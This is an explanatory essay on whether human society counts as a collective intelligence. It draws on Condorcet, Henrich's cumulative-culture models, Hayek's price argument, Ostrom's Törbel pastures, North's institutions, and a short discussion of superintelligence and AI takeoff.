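# Whether human society is a collective intelligence, and what institutions and conflict do to it

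## What it would mean for a society to be intelligent

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or make judgements better than its members could alone. Psychologists study it mostly in small teams, biologists in ant colonies and flocks, and computer scientists, more recently, in groups of AI programs. Some writers extend the idea to entire societies. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026), for example, counts thousands of years of social development among the products of collective intelligence. One objection is that societies also fight wars, neglect problems that everyone can see, and have no brain. The disagreement matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because outperforming "humans" could mean outperforming one person or a whole civilisation, which is a very different feat.

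### Ability and agency

People who call a society intelligent may be making a claim about its ability or about its agency, and the two claims have separate histories. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. This is a result about ability, and it doesn't assume that the jury is anything more than its jurors. In 1910 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler likened the ants of a colony to the cells of one animal. His comparison is much closer to a claim about agency, because it treats the colony itself as the thing that acts.

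For a society, the ability claim is that people together solve problems none of them could solve alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was." AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than any one doctor could, and the pencil, whose manufacture takes many unrelated skills.

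The agency claim is that a society has judgements and goals of its own and acts on them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that people take this for granted when they use phrases like "country A wants X". Evans and colleagues endorse a version of this claim for corporations and states, which they think act with an agency that no single member fully controls. A group that forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency is a group agent. Some philosophers grant that status to firms and states but not to humanity.

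Either claim can be true without the other. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom granted that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but denied that they are intellects. He added that they do much worse than one brain at many tasks; nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Asset markets are perhaps a purer case. A commenter on the AI Impacts page pointed out that large, predictable errors in share prices are very hard to find, yet nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear plant. The opposite case is a committee that pursues the same aim for years, but by worse means than its ablest member would have chosen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for groups of AI systems, treating the emergence of dangerous capabilities separately from that of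 dangerous goals.

The two claims need different evidence. Performance tests give evidence about a group's ability but don't show whether it has agency, because a group can score well on problems that somebody else chose for it. Whether a group could be conscious is a third question, which is outside the scope of this report, and both claims can be judged without answering it.

### What a group has to beat

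A group can be "better than its members" in several senses. Suppose three people take a ten-question quiz alone and get five, six and eight answers right, then take a similar quiz together and get seven. The group beat its members' average of six and a third but fell one short of its best member. An even harder comparison is with the pooled answers of the same people working separately. If the weaker two know some things that the strongest does not, their separate answers might together cover nine of the ten questions. By that standard, the group fell two short of what its members knew between them.

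*Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, uses "weak synergy" for a group that beats its average member and "strong synergy" for one that beats its best. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* calculates weak synergy by subtracting the members' mean score from the group's score, and strong synergy by subtracting the top member's score instead. The quiz group has a weak synergy of plus two thirds and a strong synergy of minus one. *Superminds Test* (2026), which looks for collective intelligence in societies of AI agents, uses the stricter standard, requiring a result better than any agent achieves alone. In a 1982 review of the experiments, the psychologist Gayle W. Hill compared groups separately with the average individual, the most competent individual and the pooled responses of people working alone. Hill found support for process loss, meaning performance that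 a group loses by working together, and some evidence of gains.

The same results can count for or against working in a group, depending on which individuals the group is compared with. *The Task Space* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. The real groups were compared with "nominal groups", sets of people who had done the same task alone and never interacted. The real groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the 120 group conditions, but outperformed its best member in only 26%. Counted by task, they outperformed the random member on 19 of the 20 tasks and the best member on 5.

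The best-member standard is somewhat harsh because it picks the best member after the scores are in. Part of a top score may be luck, and a real team often cannot know beforehand whom to follow.

For a whole society, by contrast, outperforming a single member is too easy a standard. In an example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A clinic that employs all ten therefore far outperforms a single therapist, but it may do no better than ten therapists in separate offices. *Superminds Test* makes the corresponding point that a society of AI agents that never read one another's output is equivalent to the same number of independent agents, however capable each may be. The most informative comparison for humanity would therefore be with the same eight billion people living in isolation. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have to compare societies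 that differ in size, in contact with their neighbours, or in their rules.

### Differing information and differing interests

Suppose a village needs a well, and there is a true answer about where the water lies. One farmer has noticed a patch of grass that stays green in August, an old woman remembers a well that ran dry, and the mason knows where the rock begins. If they share what they know honestly, the village can make a better guess than any of the three could alone. This kind of disagreement comes from differing information, so discussion should reduce it and a trial hole should settle it.

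Now suppose there is water in two places, one near the upper houses and one near the lower. A trial hole cannot show who should walk furthest each morning. The villagers may all know everything about both sites and still disagree, because they have heterogeneous interests, meaning that they want different things. They need a settlement, perhaps a vote, or a payment from the households near the well to the households far from it. Some outcomes are bad for everybody, such as a quarrel that leaves the village with no well, but no expert can identify one of the workable outcomes as the correct one.

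In practice the two kinds of difference often occur together. A family in the upper houses that has seen damp ground lower down has a reason to keep quiet about it. Once digging starts, each household has a reason to free-ride, which means sharing the benefit while leaving the work to others. A village whose members know a great deal can therefore choose the wrong site, or choose the right one and never finish the well.

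The benchmarks for group performance fit only the question about water. The definition in *Superminds Test* requires a shared scale for scoring both the individuals and the group. Depth to water is such a scale, but the walk has none, because the upper and lower houses would score the same outcome differently. One could impose a measure, such as the total distance everybody walks, but choosing the total over the length of the longest walk already means taking a side. Hu and colleagues list objective correctness and mixed motives as separate features of a task. They at first left mixed motives out of their ratings because they wanted features that apply to individuals as well as teams, and a person working alone has nobody to disagree with. Mixed motives can't be left out when assessing a society. According to *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, contested goals weaken a group's focus and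 coordination.

Villages facing such decisions usually already have institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles that shape how people deal with one another, such as markets, courts and peer-reviewed journals. Evans and colleagues note that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. In the village, a warden who writes down the result of every dig helps people share information, and a digging rota with fines for absence helps align their interests.

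Institutions help a group in a different way from smarter members. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, greater intelligence expands what a reasoner can work out from the information it receives, while institutions change how the group assembles that information. Even a group with very intelligent members and enough knowledge to solve its problem may fail, because the knowledge stays with whoever has it or because unsupported claims become common belief.

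### Superintelligence and AI takeoff

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the word means an intellect far better than people at nearly everything people use their minds for. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide from an online reading group, summarises the three forms he described. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and improves when it gains more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are in practice beyond humans, much as human tasks are beyond other animals.

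The forms suit different kinds of work. The same guide gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Collective intelligence helps most when a job can be divided into parts. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, a corporation can design every component of a smartphone but could never write an operating system in one minute, however many people it employed. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. That is a conjecture, and Einstein relied on a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades before and on a friend, Marcel Grossmann, who knew it better than he did.

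Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, as recorded in the EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry, requires a system to vastly outperform any current one. Humanity today is a current system, so no existing society qualifies. Bostrom allows that today's humanity might count as approaching collective superintelligence against a Pleistocene baseline, so the answer depends on the comparison. There may not even be a single scale for comparing intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence is an ability to reach many goals in many environments, and that it can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices about how much weight to give each goal. They have AI in mind, but societies are at least as hard to rank, since a society can build a smartphone but can't hold a conversation.

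AI takeoff is the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers describe it partly by its speed. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, medium if it lasts months or years, and fast if it is over within days. He modelled the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of each further improvement. Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow during a takeoff and recalcitrance probably to fall. He therefore thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, without ruling out a slow one, but *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to that chapter, does not find his argument persuasive. If the effort comes increasingly from AI itself, the result may be an intelligence explosion, in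 which AI ability grows rapidly because AI does the work of improving AI.

Takeoffs also differ in how many actors share in them. In a local takeoff, one AI or project pulls far ahead of everyone else; otherwise, many firms and countries advance more or less together. Speed does not determine which happens. Even a very fast takeoff could stay widely shared if rivals copied each advance within weeks, and a slow one could become local if the leader kept its methods secret for long enough.

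Bostrom's milestones for machine intelligence are matching an individual human, then matching the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally far exceeding both. The gap between the first two depends on how much people can achieve together that one person cannot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term superintelligence for systems that outperform large groups of experts, whereas Bostrom in 1998 required only that they outperform the best individual human brains. Whether an AI must outdo individuals or groups to count as superintelligent is therefore disputed.

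One view is that society is a collective brain, a network of people who learn from one another and so build up more knowledge than any of them could invent alone. Another is that most of a society's thinking happens through its institutions. A third is that firms and states are agents but humanity is not. A fourth is that conflict wastes what people could achieve together, and a fifth is that rivalry made societies capable. These views disagree about whether a society's ability lies in its people and their connections or in its rules, whether anything as large as humanity can have goals, and what happens to a society's abilities when its members want different things.

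## The view that a society is a collective brain

Nobody could make a smartphone from scratch. People can make them today because each generation inherits the tools and knowledge of the one before. Researchers call this build-up cumulative culture. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) defines it as the improvement of cultural traits over time through innovations that accumulate across people and generations. Useful changes tend to stay once people have learned them, though a small or isolated society can lose skills.

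Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, think this process explains most of what looks like genius. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares people to neurons. A thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron, and in their view an invention doesn't depend on any particular inventor. Inventions come from many people who copy one another selectively, make mistakes and combine what they have picked up. This is a claim about a society's ability, since a collective brain of this kind needs no goals of its own.

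### The case against the lone genius

When two people make the same discovery at about the same time, the coincidence is much less surprising if the ingredients were already in circulation than if the discovery required a mind that appears once in a century. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who each worked out the theory of natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled widely among islands. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and three chemists have a claim to the discovery of oxygen.

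Muthukrishna and Henrich raise the obvious objection that, out of millions of people, only Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. Since both did, neither was indispensable, but perhaps only a handful of people alive at the time could have done it. Their main reply is that exceptional ability is itself largely a product of the collective.

Another reply is that inventing something is only half of the job, because other people have to take it up. Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, offers a small model of this. Each person has a probability ε of inventing something useful alone. Anyone who doesn't invent it may learn it from k acquaintances, with probability λ for each acquaintance who has it. The share of people who end up with the invention, p, then satisfies

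p = ε + (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − λp)^k]

The term (1 − λp)^k is the probability of learning the idea from none of the k acquaintances. Suppose λ is 0.2 and only one person in a thousand would invent the idea alone. With four acquaintances each, fewer than 1% of people end up with it, but with twelve each, more than 90% do. Making the people with four acquaintances a hundred times more inventive raises their share to only about 29%. The share rises sharply at around five acquaintances, where each person who has the idea passes it to one other on average (5 × 0.2 = 1), which is also the threshold for an infection to spread.

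The model assumes a population large enough for somebody to come up with the invention. If an idea would occur to only one person in a billion, how long it takes for that person to appear could matter more than how many people anyone knows. But many inventions have existed and gone unused. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one ship in his fleet, and they stayed healthy while 110 of the 278 men on his other ships died of scurvy. The British Navy did not adopt the remedy until 1795.

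### Luck, small improvements and recombination

Muthukrishna and Henrich trace new ideas to lucky mistakes, small improvements and recombination. The microwave oven began by chance when Percy Spencer noticed that radar equipment had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber touch a hot stove and saw it toughen instead of melting. He understood why this mattered because he already knew of a rubber company's troubles with its product. A large society has more such accidents, and more people who know enough to recognise a useful one.

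Small improvements are easy to overlook because one person usually gets the credit for all of them. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. James Watt's 1769 steam engine improved on Thomas Newcomen's, which modified Thomas Savery's 1698 design.

Recombination joins previously separate ideas, as when the Wright brothers combined manned gliders with unmanned powered aircraft. Doubling the number of ideas from ten to twenty more than quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 45 to 190. Most pairs are useless, but this growth is one reason to expect invention to speed up as a society accumulates ideas. Because inventions build on existing ideas, a missing idea can also prevent a whole family of inventions. According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, only Eurasia had the wheel, and so only Eurasia had wheelbarrows, pulleys and mills.

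Nobody knows how much each source contributes. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on case studies and know of no systematic comparison. A list of famous accidental discoveries can't show what fraction of inventions came from accidents and what fraction from deliberate search.

### Size, fidelity and variety

If new ideas arise in these ways, a society can speed up innovation by changing any of three things. One is sociality, meaning how many people there are and how well they are connected. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) gives two of Henrich's examples. Innovation in Britain rose after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny, and innovation in the United States fell when Prohibition closed the saloons where people had been swapping ideas.

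Another factor is fidelity, the accuracy with which people pass on what they know. Writing, printing and schools all improve it, as does simplifying a technique so that learners have fewer steps to get wrong.

The remaining factor is variety in how people do things. Most departures from a proven method make it worse, but if learners pay attention to results, only the few improvements will spread. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore expect more innovation where people tolerate odd behaviour and where a safety net makes failure less damaging.

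More contact between people can reduce the variety of solutions they try, because they may all settle on the same one too early. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. They nearly disappeared after 1908, when Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range. The example shows a society abandoning a promising technology, but it is less clear that too much connection was the cause, since the Model T was the better buy. Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude that there is an optimal level of connection, whereas a larger population is generally better. In 2016 they thought real societies were still well below that level.

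Faithful teaching can also reduce variety. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people who inherited a theory explored fewer alternatives, whether or not the theory was accurate.

### Henrich's model of skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already expressed the three levers in one formula to explain why Tasmania's toolkit shrank after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. The formula can be applied to N people who make fishhooks with varying skill. In the next generation, every learner tries to copy the best maker. Most fall short, because fishhooks are hard to make and watching an expert reveals only part of the method. A few surpass the expert through luck or experiment.

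The loss in copying, α, is the distance between the expert's skill and the most common result among the copiers. The spread, β, measures how much the copiers' results vary. Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, and the expected skill of the best of N people drawn from it is β ln N above that average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

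The change from one generation to the next follows from two distances:

- The expert is β ln N above the average of the present generation.
- The average of the next generation is α − 0.577β below the expert, because the peak of the copiers' results lies α below the expert and their average lies 0.577β above that peak.

Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the change in average skill:

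change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves when the expert's lead over the average is larger than the loss in copying. Setting the change to zero gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the critical population, at which skill neither rises nor falls, is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. The table gives the critical population for three levels of difficulty, and the change per generation in populations of 4,000 and 1,000 learners.

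| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

Raising a skill's difficulty by only a seventh, from 7 to 8, nearly triples the number of learners needed to keep it from decaying, because far fewer of them surpass the expert. About one learner in 1,100 does so at a difficulty of 7, and about one in 3,000 at 8. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, they go on improving the easier skill while the harder one decays. A society could therefore lose its best tools and keep its simple ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

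The logarithm also means that each additional person helps less. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change per generation, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 4 billion to 8 billion. Better teaching can make up for a smaller population. At a difficulty of 8, reducing the copying loss by an eighth lowers the critical population from about 1,670 to about 616.

The model is deliberately crude, and taken literally it implies that skill rises or falls forever. In his tutorial *Model 9*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi suggests letting the copying loss grow as the skill becomes more complex. Skill would then level off, at a higher level in larger populations. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they learn. Henrich did try a different bell curve, the logistic,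 and found the same pattern, but this is a fairly mild test because the upper tails of the two curves thin out at the same rate. Archaeology and experiments are needed to test whether real societies behave like the model.

### How much of a person's cleverness is inherited

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside an Australian creek where the local people were eating well. They had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a fern, and made some too, but they didn't know how to process it properly and it poisoned them. Their companion John King survived because the local Yantruwanta people took him in. Henrich uses the story to show how little a capable adult can work out alone, even with camels, equipment and months of experience in the desert.

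The claim covers thinking as well as survival. Some languages have no number words above three or four, while a schoolchild who has learned written numerals and fractions can solve problems that the cleverest adults in many earlier societies could not have solved. Muthukrishna and Henrich go further and treat IQ as a measure of how much of a society's know-how a person has acquired. When Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, IQ rose by an estimated 3.7 points for each added year. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, children's scores rose steadily with age in villages with schools but hardly at all in those without.

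The Norwegian result is good evidence that schooling raises scores, but it does much less to explain why two children in the same classroom differ. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that genes and nutrition may play a part. Their claim that rich societies have high average scores because they are large and well connected, and not the other way round, is more speculative. Derex considers it an open question how much cumulative culture depends on individuals who can reason about causes.

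Even the modest version of the claim makes it harder to compare a group with its members. Someone who takes a quiz alone still uses words, numbers and methods that other people invented, so the "individual" score includes a large contribution from society. For the same reason, some critics of fast AI takeoff doubt that a single brilliant machine could soon outdo a civilisation.

### Secrets and free-riders

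In Henrich's 2004 model, everyone has the same interests, so nobody has a reason to hide anything. All the learners want better fishhooks, and the best maker lets everyone watch. The model therefore applies when the villagers are trying to find water, but not when they disagree about who should walk furthest to the well.

Real experts often keep their methods to themselves. In *From information free-riding to information sharing* (2025), Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues mention adze-makers in West Papua who teach only their sons or nephews, and medieval Venice, which forbade expert glassmakers to leave the city. Henrich recognised the problem in his 2009 chapter. He had found that Mapuche farmers in Chile hid their successes because they believed a neighbour's envy could make their families ill. In such a village, the N in his formula may be little larger than a household, however many people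 live there.

Mesoudi and colleagues model the problem. Inventing something costs c and brings a benefit b. An inventor who shares it receives a private reward x, such as a better reputation, while a hoarder, who keeps it secret, pays d to protect it. Everyone benefits from a shared invention, including free-riders who invent nothing, so sharers do better than free-riders only if x is greater than c, regardless of the size of b. If secrecy always works, sharers do better than hoarders only if x is greater than b − d.

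Suppose c is 0.1, x is 0.2, d is 0.05 and b is 0.2. Sharing wins because x exceeds both c and b − d, which is 0.15. But inventions become more valuable as knowledge accumulates, and once b reaches 0.3, b − d is 0.25 and hoarding becomes the better strategy. A collective brain's success can therefore undermine it, unless secrets become harder to keep or the reward for sharing also grows. Both may have happened in early modern Europe. Printing and the post made secrecy harder, and the historian Joel Mokyr, whom Mesoudi and colleagues cite, argues that scholars such as Newton shared their work openly because powerful families and governments competed to reward them for it.

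## The view that institutions do the thinking

On one view, most of a society's intelligence lies in its rules and roles, which determine who learns what, who checks it and who acts on it. The same people can therefore achieve a great deal under one set of rules and very little under another. For example, scholars shared more when patrons rewarded them for publishing, though they were no cleverer than before. The people in the roles change, and few of them understand the whole arrangement. The best-known argument for this view is about prices.

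### Hayek and the price of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no society can find the best use of its resources by logic alone, because nobody knows everyone's wants and every available resource. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. Hayek thought such knowledge of time and place was as useful as scientific knowledge, but much of it goes out of date within days. Statistics also leave it out, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

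In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a new use for it appears somewhere or a mine closes; it doesn't matter which. To illustrate with invented figures, four firms each want a tonne of tin, and the price is $20,000 a tonne. A solder maker would pay up to $40,000, an organ builder $30,000, a canner $25,000 and a toymaker $22,000. A mine closes, leaving only two tonnes, so the firms bid against one another. The toymaker drops out at $22,000 and the canner at $25,000. The price settles between $25,000 and $30,000, and the tin goes to the solder maker and the organ builder, the two firms willing to pay the most for it.

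The canner now buys glass jars. That raises the price of glass, so other users of glass economise too. Scrap dealers now find it profitable to collect old tin. In Hayek's account the effects spread to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Hardly anyone involved needs to know that a mine has closed, because each person can watch a few prices, as an engineer watches a few dials.

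Hayek called the price system a "marvel", choosing the word to shock readers out of taking it for granted. When tin becomes scarce, thousands of people use less of it, as a well-informed planner would want, although nobody decided that they should. He accepted that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

### The calculation debate

Hayek joined an argument that began in 1920, when his mentor Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not calculate rationally without market prices. Yet the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

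The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered them in the 1930s with a method of trial and error. A planning board announces a price, raises it when demand exceeds supply, and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. For example, a board with two tonnes of tin might receive orders for four at $20,000. It would then raise the price until orders fell to two tonnes, at $27,000.

In an essay published in 1967, Lange decided that even this was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. His new reply to Hayek and Robbins was "so what's the trouble?" He now saw the market as an old computing device that was slow and prone to overshoot, as in the business cycle. He also thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. For example, people don't demand television sets before there is a television industry.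 Planners in Hungary used a computer to help draw up a five-year investment plan for the cotton-fabric industry.

Lange conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that forecasts for consumer goods would still need to be confirmed by actual sales. The first concession matters far less now that computers are so much more powerful. The second comes close to Hayek's real objection, which is about the inputs. To allocate the tin, the computer needs data showing that the canner would switch to glass at $25,000. The canner may never have worked that out, and if the board hands out tin according to need, he gains by exaggerating his need, whereas in a market he would have to pay for the tin he said he needed.

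Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* identifies this as Hayek's advance on Mises, who had also stressed that people under socialism lack incentives. Hayek argued that even perfectly motivated planners would lack the information they need, because it emerges only as people trade. Faster computers therefore weaken the argument that planners can't solve the equations much more than the argument that they can't get the inputs. Sensors and stock records help planners by capturing some information that never left the shop in 1945, but they can't record a decision that the canner hasn't yet had to make.

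### What prices leave out

Suppose the mine reopens and its waste kills the fish in a river. The miners don't pay for the lost fish, so tin is too cheap and people use too much of it. Economists call such a harm to third parties an externality. People still respond to the price as they do in Hayek's example, but the price doesn't reflect the loss of the fish. Acheson (2011) cites the view that externalities are the main cause of market failure. A tax on tin could correct the price, but somebody outside the market would have to estimate the damage.

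Prices also give more weight to the wants of the wealthy, because what buyers will pay depends partly on what they own. A poor village might need solder for its water pipes but be able to pay only $15,000 for the tin. It gets none, even if clean water would do the villagers more good than a new organ would do anybody. Price changes also make some people richer and others poorer, which Lange counted among the market's disadvantages. This is a serious limit on Hayek's argument, since a market can be excellent at gathering information and still allocate goods mainly for the benefit of a few.

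### Ostrom and the cows of Törbel

Grazing on shared pasture creates externalities, because each cow leaves less grass for the others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders would inevitably ruin such land unless somebody imposed a solution from outside. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users had solved the problem themselves. The first case that Ostrom (1990) describes in detail is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people.

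In 1483 the residents signed articles regulating the use of their high pasture, forests and waste land. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money. Cheating was also hard because the villagers had to count the cows as soon as the herd went up, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. For timber, the village forester marked the trees, and the households cut them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then decided who got which stack, so nobody had much reason to make one better than another.

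Ostrom spent weeks looking for specific rules that the long-lived institutions had in common, and failed to find any. What she found was more general, a set of eight "design principles". Törbel illustrates most of them:

- The boundaries are clear. Only citizens may use the pasture, and an outsider who buys land gains no right to it.
- Costs are in proportion to benefits. Owners owe labour or fees according to how many cows they send.
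- The people who must follow the rules can change them, since all citizens vote on the village statutes.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
- Small organisations operate within larger ones, in this case the village within the canton and the canton within Switzerland.

The other two principles are quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence. The small penalties puzzled Ostrom, who had studied policing for 15 years and knew the theory that a fine must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. She came to see a first fine mainly as a way to inform people. The offender learns that the neighbours have noticed, and everyone else learns that somebody is checking, so people who keep the rules need not feel like suckers.

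Good monitoring depends on local knowledge. She illustrated this with a game between two herders. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1, so overgrazing pays whatever the other does. Now a distant agency imposes a fine of 2 for overgrazing, but it judges each herder correctly only with probability y. A herder who shows restraint is wrongly fined with probability 1 − y. If the other herder shows restraint too, restraint pays only when

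10 − 2(1 − y) > 11 − 2y

which requires y to be greater than 0.75. The condition is the same if the other herder overgrazes. An agency that is right 70% of the time therefore fails to stop the overgrazing and leaves each herder with −1.4 on average, which is worse than having no agency. Neighbours who see the same cows every day have a much better chance of clearing the threshold. This is Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge, applied to an institution that has no prices.

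Other researchers have tested the principles. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reported that her student Michael Cox had coded 33 papers on them. He judged 24 moderately or highly supportive, four neutral and five negative. Some critics pointed out that firm boundaries suit Swiss alpine pastures better than the dry parts of Africa, where herders follow the rain and use their neighbours' land in bad years. Ostrom replied that such boundaries can shift with the seasons and still be well understood.

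Survival is also a limited test, because an institution can last for centuries and treat people unequally. The 1517 rule protected the grass, but it gave the most grazing to families that already had the most hay. A few Swiss villages let every citizen send the same number of cows. Either rule can preserve the pasture, so choosing between them means deciding who gets more grazing. Villagers in Törbel may have found the choice fairly easy. According to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*, the anthropologist Robert Netting found that the village had no resident aristocracy and no recognisable group of landless workers.

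People also deserve more credit in this case than in Hayek's example of the price system, which nobody designed. The villagers wrote their rules, argued about them and voted on changes. Good rules let ordinary farmers manage a fragile pasture for five centuries, but only because the farmers could also recognise a bad rule and replace it.

### North and the cost of dealing with strangers

Everyone in Törbel knew everyone else. The economic historian Douglass North (1991) asked in *Institutions* how people cooperate when they don't know one another. He thought of institutions as constraints, including informal customs as well as formal laws. He argued that cooperation is easy when a few people deal with one another repeatedly and know one another's record, but difficult among many strangers who may never meet again.

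A merchant might send an agent overseas with a cargo worth 100. The agent earns 10 for each honest voyage, or he can vanish with the cargo. If other merchants would hire him anyway, he does better by stealing. If they would all refuse, he does better by staying honest, provided he expects to make more than ten voyages. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean could make that threat because their communities were close enough for news of a cheat to spread. Merchants elsewhere sent relatives. As trade grew beyond what families could manage, it came to depend on standard weights, notaries, consuls and merchant courts. These lowered what North calls transaction costs, the costs of finding out what one is buying and of enforcing promises.

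North's best evidence that rules matter more than cleverness is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East. Up to half of a town's workers may trade there, and they are extremely skilled at it. But nobody publishes prices, and weights and measures are only partly standardised. A trader makes money by knowing something the other side doesn't, so much of the traders' intelligence goes into keeping one another ignorant. If prices were published, the same people could spend less effort on haggling. North doesn't test this, though, and experiments on institutions are better evidence that changing the rules would be enough.

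Good rules are also expensive. North and John Wallis estimated that market spending on transactions rose from 25% of American national product in 1870 to 45% in 1970. Societies often fail to develop good rules, and North describes economic history as overwhelmingly a story of economies whose rules did not produce sustained growth. Bad rules can last because people have adapted to them. A trader who has spent years learning to haggle, for example, has little reason to want published prices. In his Nobel lecture, North also stressed the learning that societies accumulate and pass on through culture, which is close to the idea of a collective brain.

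### Courts and science

Courts can settle questions that prices and grazing rules can't, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a drug works. They leave criticism to people who want to do it. Each side's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for flaws in the other side's evidence, a judge decides what evidence is admissible, and a higher court can correct the judge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes law as a system for reasoning under uncertainty across time and between competing interpretations. It lists coordinating agents with incompatible goals among the problems law addresses.

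Science relies on rivalry in a similar way. In 2011 physicists in Italy announced that they had measured particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. They published their methods and asked others to examine the result. Within a year they had found a loose fibre-optic cable, and another team had measured the neutrinos travelling no faster than light. The procedure required only that some physicists had the means and motive to check, even if none were impartial. It works less well when everyone in a field shares a mistaken assumption, as a trial does when only one side can afford a good lawyer.

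### Is civilisation already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, took the view much further in two lectures in late 2025. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he said superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have capabilities that individuals lack. The Columbia Data Science Institute reports that he also included markets in the other lecture.

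Weyl's explanation depends on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked. When a child laughs, the onlookers learn that the others see it too, and they can act together. A society that loses common knowledge can therefore become less capable even if none of its members knows less. Weyl gives the example of China's "50 Cent Army", commenters who flood social media with distractions so that people can't form a shared understanding. He contrasts this with Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that sorts people's opinions into clusters and shows where the clusters agree.

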